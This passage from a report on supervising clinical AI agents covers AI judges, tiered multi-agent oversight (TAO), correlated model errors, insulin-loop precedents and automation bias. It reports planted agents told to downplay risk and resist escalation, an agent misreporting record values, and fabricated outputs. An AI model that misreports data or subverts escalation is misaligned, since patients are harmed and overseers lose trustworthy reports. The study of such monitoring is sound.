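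The agent's reasoning helped the judges least. It did not improve their overall performance, and it made them worse at noticing when the agent had misreported a value from the record. A fluent explanation may make a wrong value seem correct. ADVOCATE's protocol is meant to let the supervisor analyse the clinical agent's reasoning, so it might be wise for Stanford to have its system check the facts before reading the explanation.

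None of the six judges matched both the 95% detection rate and the 5% false-alarm rate in the illustration. Qwen3 32B caught 89% of errors and wrongly flagged 5% of correct work. At those rates, 330 of the 3,000 serious errors would pass instead of 150. The larger gpt-oss 120B caught 96% of errors but wrongly flagged 14% of correct work. It would let 120 serious errors pass and raise 13,580 false alarms. These judges are smaller than the best current models, which might do better.

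False alarms also make up a larger share of warnings as the clinical agent improves. Ghafouri calculates that 63% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct if 5% of actions were faulty, but only 25% would be if 1% were faulty.

MedGemma, a version of Google's Gemma 3 trained for medicine, was a worse judge than the general version. It missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges missed none. Some models also gave a wrong "safe" verdict even though their explanation mentioned a contradiction with the record. This happened in nine of the 40 wrong "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri examined.

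*Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 models and found a related failure. The models often picked out the sentence that contained the error but also labelled the corrected version of the same note as wrong, so they could find the relevant sentence but not judge whether it was correct.

Ordinary software made up for some of these weaknesses. Ghafouri also wrote a checker with fixed rules and access to the full record. The checker alone caught 71% of the errors, a majority vote of the six judges caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. The combined figure may be optimistic, because Ghafouri designed both the errors and the rules. Stanford similarly combines rules with an auditing agent.

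Neither the judges nor the rules would have caught the woman's false weight, because both check an agent's work against the record.

### Tiered Agentic Oversight

Another approach is to have a team of AI agents review a case in stages, as junior and senior staff do in a hospital. Kim, Jeong and colleagues built such a system, TAO, described in *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025). One agent decides which kinds of expertise a case needs, and another assigns agents with that expertise to three tiers. A first-tier agent might act as a nurse, a second-tier agent as a physician and a third-tier agent as a specialist.

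In TAO, each agent rates the risk as low, medium, high or critical, states its confidence, explains its reasoning and recommends whether to escalate. If any agent in a tier recommends escalation, or the tier agrees on it, the case becomes a candidate for the next tier. The higher tier can refuse the case and send it back with feedback. A final agent reads all the opinions and decides. TAO can also request human review, and often does so when its agents are confident that the risk is high, not only when they are unsure.

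The researchers compared TAO with other methods on five sets of safety questions. The table shows the results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro; higher scores are better.

| Test | One agent, no extra help | Best single-agent method | TAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical ethics (MedSafetyBench) | 4.42 | 4.56 | 4.85 |
| Attempts to provoke bad medical answers | 48.5 | 57.9 | 64.6 |
| Physical and mental health questions | 90.8 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
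| Ethical choices in triage | 53.2 | 57.1 | 62.0 |
| Misleading images with text | 84.7 | 89.2 | 90.3 |

TAO's gains over the best single-agent method range from clear to negligible. The 0.7-point gain on health questions is smaller than the uncertainty in TAO's own score. When each rival method used whichever of three models suited it best, TAO led on four of the five tests.

Another test of TAO included faulty agents told to rate risks as low, justify inaction and resist escalation. TAO's safety score fell as the number of faulty agents rose, but it stayed above those of two other multi-agent systems. Removing the first tier did more damage than removing either of the others, and putting the most capable models in that tier worked almost as well as using them in every tier. The first tier's importance makes sense because a case it wrongly classifies as routine may never reach a specialist.

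In a separate study with clinicians, expert feedback raised TAO's accuracy on triage cases from 40% to 60%. This supports adding a person to the system, but it provides little evidence on whether AI agents can supervise one another without human help.

A wider limitation is that the tests had TAO answer questions as a team, not monitor another company's agent as it changed a patient's treatment. The team could also outvote the planted agents more easily than it could overcome a shared weakness, because the other agents did not have the same fault. Kim, Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that their agents could make correlated errors, especially if they use the same underlying model.

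### Errors that models from different vendors share

A supervisor from a different vendor may still share the blind spots of the agent it checks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that more accurate models tend to agree more often when they are wrong, even if different companies built them. As models improve, they make fewer errors, but a second model may be less likely to detect the ones that remain.

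Evidence from 2026 points the same way. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry as much information:

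9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise the panel above the equivalent of about 2.6 independent votes.

Results on medical records are similar. Combining Ghafouri's six judges barely improved on the best one. A majority vote caught only 35% of misreported values, the hardest errors to catch, while the judges separately caught an average of 49%.

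Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a different vendor helps so little. They consider two models that judge the same false claims. If the models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of them, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both accept is:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Two models will accept some of the same false claims by chance, and more if they share weaknesses. In tests of 15 models, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, both would accept 9.8% of them at the higher correlation and 8.2% at the lower one. Keeping the higher correlation but using a supervisor that accepts only 15% of false claims would give 8.1%, about the same benefit.

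The benefit of mixing model families was even less certain. Depending on how the researchers interpreted the models' judgements, shared acceptance of false claims either fell from 9.8% to 8.9% or rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A clinic should therefore choose a supervisor mainly for its accuracy on the clinic's own cases, and treat a different vendor as a modest bonus.

Models can all make some of the same errors even when the correlation between pairs of models is low. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the share that the correlations between pairs predicted. That estimate rests on only 17 problems, and the studies used mathematics problems and sentence pairs rather than medical tasks. Still, the studies consistently indicate that a second opinion from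 another AI is worth less than the number of vendors suggests.

People may be more independent checks on an AI agent than another agent would be, because they fail for different reasons. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that clinicians get tired and tend to give recent diagnoses too much weight, while AI models invent facts and are sensitive to the order of information. It also warns that models trained on human writing may have learned human mistakes, so a hospital has to test clinicians and models on the same cases to measure how much their errors overlap.

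### The case for AI supervision and the objections

The main argument for AI supervision is scale. If a clinician needed one minute per action, checking all 100,000 would take about 1,670 hours, while checking the 7,700 flags would take about 130 hours. An AI supervisor could also respond within a second at night, so a patient who needed a new dose would not have to wait until morning.

An AI supervisor would not get tired, but its judgements could still vary. When Ghafouri repeated a sample of the tests, the judges gave the same verdict 93.4% of the time.

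How much a supervisor helps also depends on what it replaces. If nobody would otherwise check the agent, even the half-blind supervisor in the illustration would prevent 1,425 of the 3,000 serious errors. Replacing clinicians who approved every action would improve safety only if the supervisor caught more errors than they did.

The most serious objection to having one AI agent supervise another is that both may have the same blind spots. Supporters can reply that a supervisor need not be perfect, and that fixed rules and independent data can catch some of the errors it misses. This is a good reply for errors such as a skipped blood test, which a rule can detect. It is weaker for the woman's false weight, unless the supervisor can ask for her to be weighed again. The verifier that stopped every harmful prescription in an earlier experiment had the correct answers, which no clinic's supervisor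 will have.

A second objection is that a supervisory agent has no duty. A nurse who knowingly lets a dangerous dose through can lose her licence, but an agent faces no such penalty. One reply is that a heart monitor has no duty either, and hospitals rely on it because people remain responsible for using it properly. This reply holds only if a particular person is responsible for the supervisory agent, including deciding how readily it flags a case and when it should be switched off. If clinicians no longer approve each action, the health system has to assign that responsibility to someone.

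The supervising agent also needs to be checked, and another AI above it could repeat the same blind spots. For this, ADVOCATE relies on outside evaluation by Johns Hopkins and by a consortium led by the Duke Clinical Research Institute (DCRI). DCRI says the consortium will rigorously evaluate both the clinical agents and their supervisors. But an evaluation before launch cannot cover every later change to the models or the patients, so a clinic would need its own checks.

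It could plant known errors in test cases, as Ghafouri did, and count how many the supervisor catches. It could also audit a random sample of the actions the supervisor approved. In the illustration, 1,000 approved actions would contain about two serious errors if the supervisor worked as intended, and about 17 if it could not detect half of the serious errors. An audit of that size would probably reveal the difference, while a count of flags would suggest the wrong conclusion.

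The auditors would have to recognise the errors, however, and in the woman's case that would take a telephone call or a second scale.

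## Have machines from different makers ever been allowed to treat patients together?

Yes, in automated insulin delivery, one company's sensor can measure a person's glucose while another company's software calculates the insulin dose and commands a pump to deliver it. The software changes doses day and night without anyone approving each one. Unlike language-model agents, these narrow control systems handle only one drug and cannot read or write free text. They are still the closest precedent for the woman's three agents, and their trials and failures are on the public record.

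### From reading to dose

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too much insulin can make them lose consciousness. With too little, their glucose rises and acids called ketones can build up in the blood, an emergency called diabetic ketoacidosis. Always giving less insulin therefore does not make a dosing system safe.

Tandem Diabetes, an American pump maker, describes how its t:slim X2 pump works with a sensor from Abbott, the FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus:

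1. The sensor sends a glucose reading to the pump every minute.
2. Tandem's dosing algorithm, Control-IQ+, predicts where the person's glucose is heading.
3. Every five minutes, the algorithm adjusts the flow of insulin to fit the prediction. It can also give an extra dose to correct high glucose.
4. New readings show the effect, and the cycle repeats.

At that pace the algorithm can adjust the insulin 288 times a day. Medtronic's dosing software also runs inside a pump, according to a regulatory filing that Innolitics republishes. CamAPS FX, from the British company CamDiab, is instead a phone app that can take readings from an Abbott sensor and control a pump made by Ypsomed, so three companies' products can treat one patient together.

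The user still has work to do, especially at meals. According to *Sensor FAQs*, a guide for users of a dosing app, users enter the carbohydrates they are about to eat, look at the suggested dose, and then deliver or change it. They can also turn off the automatic mode. In the terms used earlier, the user approves the meal doses and only watches the rest.

### Three categories of interchangeable part

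The FDA, the American regulator, responded to requests from two companies by creating a separate device category for each part of the loop, with rules for connecting that part to the others.

| Part | FDA category | First product | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Integrated continuous glucose monitoring system | Dexcom G6 | March 2018 |
| Pump | Alternate controller enabled infusion pump | Tandem t:slim X2 | February 2019 |
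| Dosing software | Interoperable automated glycemic controller | Tandem Control-IQ | December 2019 |

The sensor's accuracy matters most because everything else depends on it. The FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) sets accuracy limits for each glucose range. Between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre, a clinical study must show with 95% confidence that more than 70% of readings are within 15% of a laboratory measurement, and more than 99% are within 40%. If the true value is 150, any reading from about 128 to 172 falls within the 15% limit.

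Some errors could reverse the treatment, and the worst of these are not allowed at all. No reading in the study may be below 70 when the true value is above 180, or above 180 when the true value is below 70. The maker must also show that gaps in the sensor's data are never long enough to stop a connected device from working as intended.

Under FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022), the dosing software may take glucose readings only from a sensor in the first category and command only a pump in the second, unless the FDA accepts an alternative. The software's label must list the specific combinations that users may set up. The software must authenticate each connected device, exchange information with it, such as battery level and errors, and keep operating safely if it receives a value outside the agreed bounds.

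A lost signal must not leave the patient without safe treatment. FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) gives the example of a pump that returns to a safe rate programmed in advance. CamDiab says that if its app becomes unavailable, the pump likewise delivers its pre-set background rate.

Both the pump and the dosing software must keep a log of commands, confirmations, faults, alarms and lost connections. If a dosing error in a system of connected parts can't be traced, the FDA treats that as a risk to the patient in its own right. Each log covers messages between different companies' products, where Reid and colleagues found that organisations' records usually fail to link up.

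The maker of the dosing software must also have a detailed plan setting out who, among itself and the makers of the connected devices, reports injuries, handles complaints and investigates. The FDA order lets the companies decide how to divide this work, but requires them to do so before anyone is hurt.

### What the trials found

Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues tested Control-IQ with a Dexcom sensor in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (New England Journal of Medicine, 2019). Of the 168 participants, 112 used Control-IQ and 56 used a sensor and a pump without automatic dosing. Average time in the target range, 70 to 180, rose from 61% to 71% in the Control-IQ group and stayed at 59% in the other group. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. One person in the Control-IQ group had ketoacidosis, and nobody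 in either group had severe low glucose.

Both groups had a sensor and a pump, so the gain came from letting the algorithm act. The trial did not compare parts from several makers with a system from a single maker, so it supports the combination the researchers tested but provides little evidence about mixing makers in general.

Later evidence from children is less reassuring. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents*, which pools several trials, reports eight cases of ketoacidosis among 519 young people, seven of them in the groups with automated delivery. The pooled rate with automated delivery was about 2.2 times that of the control groups (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 4.4). Eight cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the higher rate is a concern.

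Another review of randomised trials, *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, found no consistent excess of ketoacidosis with automated delivery. Investigators attributed the cases that did occur to failures of the infusion set, which carries insulin from the pump into the body, or to people not using the device as directed. No trial showed more low glucose with automated delivery, and several showed less. Among very young children, however, 60% of those with automated delivery had an adverse event, compared with 32% of those under standard care.

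If a child's tubing comes loose, the algorithm can command more insulin as glucose rises, but none of it reaches the child. Finding that the algorithm was not at fault does not help the child, who depends on every part of the system, including the parts without software.

### Abbott's falsely low readings

On 24 November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced that some of its Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors were giving falsely low glucose readings. The fault came from one of several production lines. About 3 million sensors from that line had gone to the United States, and roughly half of them had already expired or been used. Abbott had received reports worldwide of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths potentially associated with the fault. Fifty-seven of the events and none of the deaths occurred in the United States.

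By 7 January 2026 the count had reached 860 serious injuries, with deaths still at seven, according to FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. These counts are based on reports of possible links and could be too high or too low. In February the agency put the recall in its most serious class. PSL Hub's *Patients alarmed after glucose monitors used by diabetics are recalled* describes a family in Oakland, California, who attribute a relative's death to the equipment, although Abbott's November count included no American deaths.

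Abbott and the FDA warn mainly that someone who sees a falsely low glucose reading might eat too much carbohydrate, or skip or delay insulin. A linked pump can also respond to a false low by automatically reducing insulin. Pinnacle Health's *Freestyle Libre 3 Plus sensor manufacturing issue*, a notice from a New Zealand health network, warned that this could happen to people using Ypsomed's pump with CamAPS. Their glucose and ketones could then become very high while the sensor still showed low glucose.

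The fault did reach linked dosing systems, though how many people it harmed that way is unknown. New Zealand's national health service began an incident response after reports that included patients admitted to intensive care for ketoacidosis, but the notice does not give the number of these patients whose pumps were linked to the sensor.

The error passed through the loop much as the false weight passed through the woman's three agents. Suppose a person's true glucose is 250 and the sensor shows 65. The message has the right format, comes from a genuine sensor and contains a plausible number. The dosing software cuts the insulin, which would be right if the reading were correct. The pump doesn't switch to its fallback rate, because the signal is working. Later readings would normally reveal a bad dose, but here they come from the same sensor.

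Sensors with errors that large would have failed the accuracy study the FDA requires for this category. But the study tests only a sample of sensors, and this fault came from a production line. The order also requires checks during manufacturing and before release, which evidently did not stop the faulty sensors from reaching patients.

### Who warned whom

Abbott's accounts of the discovery differ in emphasis. In its press announcement, the company attributes the discovery to internal testing. *Urgent Medical Device Correction*, the notice on its recall website, says the company learned of the problem through monitoring in which users reported false lows. Both may be true if the reports led to the tests. Either way, people who noticed readings that did not fit helped detect the problem.

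Abbott sent the warning to customers, clinicians and distributors. According to the *Safety notice* from the Luxembourg government's Pharmacy and Medicines Division, Abbott reported that patients had received it by email, in Abbott's own app or in CamAPS FX, another company's app.

A recall in New Zealand shows that such a system can appear to reach everyone and still miss some people. On 28 November, Medsafe's *Recall of FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus CGM sensors (some batches only)* (2025) told clinicians that they did not need to contact patients, because an in-app message would have reached them. *FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus sensors*, a notice from Pharmac, the country's medicines funding agency, also said that Abbott had contacted everyone who might be affected.

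The later notice from Pinnacle Health reported that some users appeared not to have received or understood the warnings. Suppliers had probably sent out some affected sensors after the recall. Telephone health services then began contacting about 1,800 users.

Patients who were warned still had to find the sensor's serial number and enter it on a website. Abbott's *Frequently Asked Questions* directs people with a linked pump to the pump's manual or to a menu in CamAPS FX. Abbott also advised patients to prick a finger and use a blood glucose meter whenever the readings did not match their symptoms. That gives an independent measurement, but only if the patient suspects a problem.

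### When the safeguard causes the harm

The sensors can also read falsely high. In September 2024 the FDA announced a recall of some Libre 3 sensors because of this risk, with two reported injuries, according to ACP's *Recall, expanded indication for different CGMs* (2024). A linked system could respond to such a reading by giving too much insulin.

Other faults arise between products. In March 2026, an FDA recall entry described a problem between Beta Bionics' pump software and Dexcom's G7 sensor. Readings could arrive late, and the pump then switched to dosing without the sensor. In that mode it gave only background insulin and the meal doses the user requested, and it corrected for high or low glucose only if the user entered a blood test reading. This could last until the user replaced the sensor. The FDA attributed the problem to control of software changes, so a combination that had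 worked could stop working after an update.

A complete stop can do more damage. Tandem's Mobi insulin pumps have an alarm meant to protect patients from undetected blockages in the tubing. In some pumps, the alarm went off when there was no blockage, and insulin delivery stopped until the user responded. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), a news article on the recall, reports 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths as of 28 October 2026.

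### Which conditions carry over to AI agents

Limits on messages and actions carry over most easily. The woman's clinic could accept weights for dosing only from scales of proven accuracy, in a fixed format, and let vendor B's agent adjust her diuretic dose only within a range set by her cardiologist. As the Abbott case shows, such limits can make faulty readings rarer and restrict the harm they cause, but they cannot catch every faulty reading.

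The idea of a safe fallback also applies to medicines, though the fallback should be a treatment and not merely a stop. For the woman, it might be the last dose a clinician approved, 40 mg a day. Her agents would need to return to that dose if the data stopped or looked doubtful. They would also need to alert someone, because 40 mg would be too little if she really were retaining fluid.

The three organisations could also agree in advance who investigates a suspect reading, who can halt dose changes and who tells the patient. New Zealand's experience suggests adding a duty to confirm that warnings arrived. If vendor A found a fault in its scales, a person at the clinic, not just its agent, would have to know which patients' doses had depended on those scales. Product liability law would still govern compensation for any harm.

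The main reason for caution is that insulin dosing is guided by an unusually good measurement. The sensor measures glucose, which the treatment is meant to control, every minute. The woman weighs herself once a day, and body weight is only a rough guide to excess fluid. The right diuretic dose also depends on her kidneys, her blood pressure and how she feels. A wrong dose could harm her for days before it affected any number in her record.

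The insulin software also has only a few options, which are to give more insulin, less or none. Its developers can simulate a vast number of situations and test named combinations of devices. An AI agent with access to a clinic's prescribing system might choose among thousands of drugs, and it may work with systems that nobody has tested it with. A vendor can also change the agent's underlying model, so the Beta Bionics fault is a relevant warning.

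A clinic could restrict its agent to one drug, one range and a few approved devices, like an insulin controller. The record of insulin controllers would then be better evidence for the agent's safety, but the clinic would have less reason to use a language model. It might still want one to interview patients about their symptoms, which an insulin pump cannot do.

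## Does human review catch the errors, and where should it sit?

People who review an AI's work catch many of its errors, but they also accept some wrong advice and make mistakes they would have avoided on their own. They do better when they have time and can check the advice against other evidence. Few clinics could review every action that carefully, so they have to choose which steps a person checks. In the invented woman's case, the best point for review is just before her diuretic dose changes.

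### Automation bias in recent trials

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when their own judgement or the evidence contradicts it. Researchers measure it by giving clinicians advice that the researchers know to be wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult or ignore suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half the physicians received the original suggestions. The other half received suggestions that the researchers had altered to include errors in three of the six cases.

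The group given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. The flawed-advice group's scores include three cases in which the advice was sound, so the errors probably lowered scores by more than 14 points in the cases where they occurred. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

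A larger American study is closer to the woman's case because it included heart failure and treatment with diuretics. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat hospital patients who were struggling to breathe. The clinicians worked first without AI and then with a model that estimated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease.

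When the model was wrong, seeing its estimate lowered clinicians' share of correct treatment decisions from 62% to 50%. They failed to give 41% of needed treatments, up from 31% without AI, and gave more unneeded ones. Accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points among physicians and 18 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, but the study was too small to compare these groups reliably.

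Experience only partly protects reviewers from accepting an AI's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built the readers' confidence in the system. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers. An agent that has been right about a clinic's patients for months could build the same kind of confidence.

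### Studies in which review worked

Other studies are more encouraging. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI help. The AI was wrong in 120 of them (2.3%). Adopting an AI error did harm, by the researchers' strict definition, in only 12 readings. Accuracy improved overall.

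In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, they gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. In another 29, the AI's estimate led them to correct a mistake. Time pressure did not make experts abandon correct judgements more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

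Cardiologists also caught most of the clinically significant fabrications by Google's medical model AMIE in the trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*. These fabrications appeared in 6.5% of the model's responses. Cardiologists and the AI together made fewer errors overall.

These results are compatible with those of the trials that planted errors. A trial with errors in half the cases measures how people respond to bad advice, while the lung study's results also reflect how rarely a good system gives bad advice. A clinic needs to know both how often an agent makes errors and how often reviewers catch them. If an agent made serious errors in 3,000 of 100,000 actions and its reviewers caught 70% of them, 900 would still take effect.

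The successful reviewers also had evidence to check the AI's output against. A pathologist can look at the tissue, and a cardiologist can open the test results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. A nurse who receives the woman's dose request has only a reading from a home scale, which the nurse can't check.

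The wider literature does not establish how well review protects patients. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) examined 140 studies, about 86% of which reported positive results. Most of the studies concerned diagnosis and measured short-term task performance. Only four of the 26 studies on choosing or planning treatment used patient outcomes to measure success.

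### What the reviewer sees

Showing reviewers how reliable the advice is can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

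The ratings were averages from three other AI models, so they would be least useful for errors that several models share. Given the woman's weight and the published threshold, all three might have rated the higher dose as sound, and a nurse would have seen a green light.

Strong and colleagues found that 22 of 53 studies on AI explanations or displays of uncertainty reported that some formats increased mental effort or made people rely on the AI too much. A fact the AI left out may help a reviewer more than a fluent account of its reasoning. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026) gives the example of a sepsis algorithm that recommends fluids without accounting for the patient's kidney failure. A reviewer who sees only the recommendation and the signs of sepsis would have little reason to object.

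*For the record*, a review of AI tools that draft clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But it warns that reviewers may also struggle to notice what a draft leaves out, because there is nothing on the page to correct. The woman's request would leave out her symptoms, so the screen should show that nobody has asked about them.

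### The cost of reviewing everything

Suppose a health system's agents take 100,000 actions a year and a clinician spends three minutes on each:

100,000 × 3 minutes = 300,000 minutes = 5,000 hours

That is roughly a year's work for three full-time staff. Three minutes is enough to open the record and compare a few values, but probably not to call a patient. In a simulation cited in *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes just to edit a draft note. At that rate, the total would be 7,500 hours.

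Supervising agents would also change clinicians' work. For *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (2026), Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues interviewed 25 physicians and nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026. The participants hoped agents would relieve them of routine administration, but expected new work monitoring the agents, checking their output and handling exceptions. They also expected to answer for actions an agent had initiated, which Mache and colleagues call "delegating action without delegating responsibility".

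These were mostly expectations about systems the participants had not yet used, but they point to a practical problem. A nurse who is answerable for 200 dose changes a day needs enough time to judge them and the power to refuse them.

### Six ways to arrange review

An organisation can require human approval for every action, or only for actions selected by risk, by the agent's uncertainty or at random. It can also delay an action so that someone has time to cancel it, or audit the action afterwards.

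| Design | What it catches | What it misses | What the reviewer must see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Errors that the available evidence reveals | Errors that a tired or hurried reviewer accepts | The old and new treatment, with the original data |
| Approval by risk level | Errors in actions that the rules class as dangerous | Errors in supposedly routine actions | The same, plus the reason for the risk level |
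| Escalation on uncertainty | Errors in cases that the agent finds doubtful | Confident errors | What is uncertain, and what further evidence could settle it |
| Random sampling before action | A small share of every kind of error | Most individual errors | The full case, presented like any other |
| Delayed execution with a right to cancel | Errors that someone notices in time | Errors that nobody looks for | An alert, the deadline and a working way to cancel |
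| Audit | Patterns across many cases | Harm that has already happened | The full chain of messages and the patient's later condition |

Approval by risk level saves the most time when few actions are dangerous. If 10% of the 100,000 actions needed approval, review time would fall to 500 hours. The rules should depend on the action and the patient, such as "any increase in a diuretic for someone over 75". If the agent assigned the risk level, it would rely on the same data that may have misled it. The woman's request looked routine to all three agents, but a rule about dose increases would have sent it to a nurse.

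Escalating uncertain cases appears to use clinicians' time even better, because they see only the hard cases. Jabbour and colleagues tested a favourable version of this with a second group of clinicians, in which the system withheld the model's wrong estimates and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". Treatment accuracy was 55%, compared with 50% when clinicians saw the wrong estimates and 62% when they worked without AI. The difference between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant.

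The deferral stopped clinicians from giving more unneeded treatments, but they still missed 42% of needed ones, compared with 31% without AI. Some may have taken the lack of an estimate as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it was not one. Clinicians who had used such tools before were barely affected. The system in the study withheld every wrong estimate because the researchers knew the right answers, whereas a real agent would have to predict which of its estimates were wrong.

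For the woman's clinic, this suggests that a message such as "uncertain, please review" is a poor handover. If the message were "weight gain comes from one scale and no one has confirmed it", the nurse would know what to do next and would be less likely to conclude that a patient who really is retaining fluid needs no treatment.

Random sampling mainly shows how often an agent errs. Reviewing a 2% sample of the 100,000 actions would take 100 hours. If 3% of all actions were serious errors, the sample would contain about 60, enough to estimate the true rate at between roughly 2.3% and 3.8%. But the other 2,940 or so errors would go ahead unless something else stopped them. A clinic could use sampling to check whether the actions it has classed as routine really are.

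Delayed execution works well when an action can wait and someone has a reason to review it. A clinic might hold each dose change for four hours and alert the nurse on duty. If she is too busy to respond, her silence counts as consent and the change goes through. If the change required her approval, it would be delayed instead. Whether an unreviewed change or a delay is worse depends on the drug and how ill the patient is.

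An audit can find problems that no single case reveals. The woman's record shows a plausible gain of 2.5 kg, but an auditor who saw that six patients with the same model of scale had become dehydrated would suspect the scale. The auditor would need the monitoring company's records as well as the clinic's. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, describes how people who monitor automated systems overlook problems that the system fails to flag, which is another reason to look beyond flagged cases.

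### A checkpoint before the dose change

A person could check the woman's case when the weight arrives, when the agent proposes a new dose, or when the pharmacy dispenses it.

Having staff check every weight would be wasteful. A clinic with 1,000 such patients would receive 1,000 readings a day, and checking them at three minutes each would take 50 hours. Most readings lead to no action, and one morning's weight can look normal even if the scale has been drifting for a week. Software can do the first check by requesting a second weighing on a different scale after a sudden change.

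Dispensing is a late stage at which to catch errors. The pharmacist sees an ordinary dose, may not know the reason for it, and would have to contact the clinic to resolve any doubts. The pharmacist's check is still a useful second barrier, especially against interactions with other drugs.

A false number first affects treatment when the dose is changed. Dose changes happen much less often than weighings, and the clinic can stop one without recalling any tablets. The clinic also has the woman's record and the authority to prescribe. If the 1,000 patients generated 20 proposed changes a day and each took ten minutes to review, including a telephone call, review would take a little over three hours a day.

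The nurse would need to see the current and proposed doses, the daily weights and the scale they came from, recent blood pressure and kidney results, and a list of missing information. The screen could also include the question "What evidence, apart from the scale, suggests that the woman is retaining fluid?", to which the answer here would be "none".

The nurse's phone call matters more than the approval button because, if she only compared the request with the record, she would find a weight gain that met a published threshold and probably approve it. By phone, she could ask about swollen ankles, breathlessness and dizziness, and arrange for the woman to be weighed on another scale. The woman's dementia may make her answers unreliable, so the nurse might need to speak to the daughter too.

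The nurse could also record her own view before she sees the agent's proposed dose. The clinic could then see how often its nurses change their minds after seeing the agent's answer, and in which direction. This would not prevent automation bias, because the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* also made an estimate first and still abandoned some correct judgements.

A patient with real fluid overload cannot wait indefinitely for this check, so the clinic would need a time limit, after which the request goes to another clinician. If the limit triggered automatic approval instead, requests would go through without review whenever the clinic was short of staff.

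### Laws that require a person's decision

Most American laws on this subject concern insurers, and the best-known example of the problem they address is older than today's agents. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program had picked out claims in which the test or procedure did not match the listed diagnosis, and doctors signed the denials in batches. At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, compared with 15,000 hours at three minutes each.

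Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the program was simple sorting technology, not AI, and sped up payment for routine services. It also said the program did not deny anyone care because the review took place after treatment. Patients could still be billed. Some sued, and in 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of their case to proceed. Whatever the outcome, the episode shows that a doctor's signature is weak evidence that a doctor has considered the patient's case.

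Several states have since reserved certain decisions for clinicians. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, requires that a licensed physician or other competent health professional make any decision to deny, delay or change care based on medical necessity. According to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, Texas's SB 815 allows only a qualified human reviewer to decide that care is unnecessary, inappropriate or experimental. The law also lets the state's insurance department audit how insurers use AI in these reviews.

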